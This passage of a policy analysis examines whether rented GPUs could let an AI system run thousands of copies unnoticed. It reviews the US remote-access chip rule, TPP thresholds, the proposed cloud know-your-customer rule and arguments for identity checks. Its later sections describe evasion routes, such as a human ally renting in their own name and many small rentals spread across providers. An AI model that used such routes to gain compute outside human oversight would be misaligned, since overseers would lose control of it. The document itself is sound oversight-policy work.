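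Governments have known much less than the sellers. In August 2026, a US agency was still working out how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have also reached China despite export controls, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). That is about seven times the power that a million reference agents would need in the ideal case. As far as anyone knows, these were mostly not secret purchases by unknown buyers, but the figure shows that a very large amount of hardware can reach a place where a government has tried to block it.

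### The US remote-access rule

Until November, US export controls did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips abroad that it could not legally buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

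The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that exception. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to certain companies.

These companies are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The list includes more than 20 countries, among them China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule applies to data centers "wherever located" if they serve companies from those places, although Johnson describes the data centers as being in the listed countries.

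According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, computing power counts as significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, either at one data center or across several that share work and data as a single system.

The rule also applies to chips that a data center already has. If the operator later starts serving such companies above the threshold, it needs a license. Operators that were already doing so before the rule came out must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. The bureau will decide applications case by case. Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

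A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US companies that file monthly reports are exempt from this part, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, so the threshold may still change.

### What the threshold means in GPUs

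Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's peak speed, adjusted for the size of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The B200's rating is about 4,500 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000. The threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

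12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 333 B200s

Epoch AI's conversion of 2.5 H100s per B200 would give a slightly lower figure of about 300 B200s. Either number of B200s could run roughly 3,000 reference agents in the ideal case and would rent for about $20 million a year. At half speed, the same hardware would do the work of about 1,500 agents.

TPP ignores memory, which determines how many agents a server can hold. The same threshold therefore allows different numbers of agents on different chips:

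| Chip | Chips at the threshold | Reference agents, ideal | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 760 | 3,000 | $20 million |
| H200 | 760 | 4,700 | $43 million |
| B200 | 333 | 3,300 | $21 million |

The H200's extra memory lets it run more than 1.5 times as many agents as the H100, even though its TPP is no higher. The H100 figure assumes that each pair of servers shares one copy of the weights, because the weights would leave almost no room for the agents' caches on a single server with eight H100s.

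### Why the rule is not a general alarm

A French, Japanese or American company could rent ten times the threshold without triggering this requirement. The rule's summary refers to overseas data centers, and the license requirement applies to moving chips to or within foreign countries, so chips that never leave the United States seem to fall outside it, even if a Chinese company rents them.

An AI system acting on its own has no headquarters, so whether the rule covered its rental would depend on the person or company named in the contract. The supplier or data center operator would file the license application, and might not know that an AI system was behind the customer.

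But the rule may lead providers to ask every customer more questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers to examine their customers' direct and indirect owners, and a provider has to look into a company's ownership to know that it has no Chinese parent. A company with unclear ownership could therefore find it harder to rent a large cluster for any purpose.

Chip sellers have reportedly gone further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers have told neoclouds they won't supply GPUs if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies. If sellers enforce this, a neocloud could lose its supply over a rental far below 12,000,000 TPP, so it has a strong reason to check even small customers.

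### The unfinished rule on identifying cloud customers

The US government has been considering general identity checks for cloud customers since January 2021, when an executive order told the Commerce Department to propose them. That order was a response to hackers, who could rent American servers for an attack and quickly switch to new ones if discovered. A second order, in October 2023, added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

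The department proposed a rule to implement both orders in January 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) contains the text, in which KYC stands for "know your customer", the banking industry's term for identity checks. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a US provider would have to collect:

- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet
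- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses the account
- for a company, the names of its beneficial owners, who are people with substantial control or at least a 25 percent share

The provider would have to verify the customer's identity through documents or other methods, and decide in advance when to refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify. It would also have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to run the same checks. Customers would be exempt once the provider established that they and their owners were US persons.

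The proposal had no minimum size, so even a free trial would count. But it covered only services on which customers can run software they choose. That includes rented GPUs but probably not tokens bought through an API, where the customer uses a model the developer has already set up.

The rule was still a proposal when AGORA collected the text in March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 order on which the training reports were based. The identity checks were based on the 2021 order, which Trump had issued during his first term.

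Members of Congress have since tried to create similar duties by law. A bill that Congressman Josh Gottheimer drafted in January would make US cloud companies verify the identity of all foreign customers and pass the result to intelligence agencies if a customer had links to certain foreign entities (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would probably be unnecessary if the 2024 proposal had become binding.

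Gottheimer's next proposal, the Cloud Security Act, was much weaker. He introduced it in June with Congressman John Moolenaar. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation on remote access.

Some export licenses already require identity checks. A January rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This requirement applies only to chips exported under those licenses.

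In April 2022, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a broader rule that requires cloud companies and data centers to keep customers' verified names and addresses, ownership and stated purpose for at least five years. The records could help investigators, but the rule does not require providers to report large rentals.

### Why training thresholds miss running copies

The 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for training one model. The training also had to run on a cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second. The 2024 proposal defined training as a process in which a model learns from data, so running a finished model would not have counted.

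Even if it had, the threshold would have been far too high to detect a few thousand copies. A reference agent on Kimi K2.6 needs about 7 × 10^13 operations a second:

10^26 ÷ (7 × 10^13) = 1.4 × 10^12 seconds, or about 45,000 years

45,000 agents would take a year to perform the threshold number of operations, and 3,000 agents would take about 15 years. The cluster condition of 10^20 operations a second is just as high. It corresponds to about 22,000 B200s at their eight-bit rating, which in the ideal case could run 220,000 reference agents for $1.4 billion a year.

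The European Union's AI Act also relies on a training threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The resulting duties apply to the model's developer. The Act doesn't require cloud companies to identify customers who run an existing model.

The remote-access rule avoids this gap for the customers it covers, because TPP measures the hardware regardless of its use. The rule's text mentions both training and running advanced models. A TPP threshold could apply to all customers, though no government has proposed using the 12,000,000 figure that way.

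### The case for wider checks

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an early case for identity checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of any customer using more than a certain amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The threshold would change as technology improved, and smaller customers would be largely unaffected.

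Egan and Heim's main argument is that rented computing is easier to control than chips in a buyer's possession, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time. The provider has even more control over running copies than over training, since a customer can download the weights and leave once training ends, but copies need hardware for every hour they run.

Heim and colleagues extended the argument in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They suggest that providers should secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules. They think providers could often tell whether a customer is training or running a model, and estimate how much computing power it uses, mostly from information they already have and without reading the customer's data. But knowing that a customer runs a language model on 300 GPUs would not show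 whether a person was in charge of it, since many ordinary businesses run models at that scale.

The cost of the checks was one of the main objections to the American proposal, and most people who commented on the department's early plans thought that compliance would be burdensome and expensive for providers. The cost is a serious problem for cheap accounts but less so for large GPU rentals. If verifying a customer took $1,000 of staff time, it would add only 0.2 percent to a year's rent for one server with eight B200s. Checking only rentals above a minimum size would therefore remove much of the cost, although a high minimum would let more copies run unchecked.

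Privacy is harder to protect with a minimum size alone. The proposed records would link people's names to their payments and to when and where they used an account. The records could be stolen, and some customers, such as journalists or dissidents, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Commenters wanted the rule to be consistent with European and Californian privacy law. The proposal would restrict access to the records and suggests encrypting them, but the provider would still have to hold them.

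Commenters also warned that American companies could lose business because of the proposal's power to block customers from particular countries. Strict identity checks could have the same effect if customers moved to foreign providers. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so US rules could reach most of it. The remaining 29 percent could still run about 23 million reference agents in the ideal case, if all of it were available.

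Export controls give the United States some influence over foreign providers too, because many of them need Nvidia's chips. The government could make identity checks a condition of supplying those chips, as it already does for some exports to China. Foreign governments might resent this, and it would give providers another reason to buy chips elsewhere.

Some commenters doubted that identity checks would work, because skilled criminals know how to avoid them. An AI system with a human ally might not need to avoid them, since the ally could rent the servers under their own name. However, the provider would then have the name of a real person whom the police could question, which it may not get from an email address and a payment method.

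### Whether many small purchases would stand out

Many separate small rentals would be harder to notice than one large one. Each provider knows its own customers, and no public body adds up what one buyer rents from all of them. The remote-access rule counts data centers together only if they work as a single system. A copy of a large open-weight model can run on one server, so running many copies does not require a cluster large enough to draw notice.

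Small purchases may be harder to detect than the published cases make them look, because those cases involve people who didn't pay for the computing they used. Parks left unpaid bills, and most victims of stolen access eventually see charges they don't recognise, but a customer who pays in full gives neither warning.

Small purchases still leave records. Every account needs a name and a way to pay, and providers can look for connections between accounts. Identity records like those in the 2024 proposal would help investigators find these connections, but mainly after they had a reason to look. The proposal would not have created a shared register in which a large total alone could trigger an alert.

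It is harder to run many copies of a closed model without being noticed. Only Anthropic and the companies it permits to host Claude serve legitimate copies, so Anthropic could compare activity across many accounts and close those that seemed to belong together. Open-weight models are the cheapest to run in many copies, and any company with enough GPUs can host them, so no single company can see all the copies.
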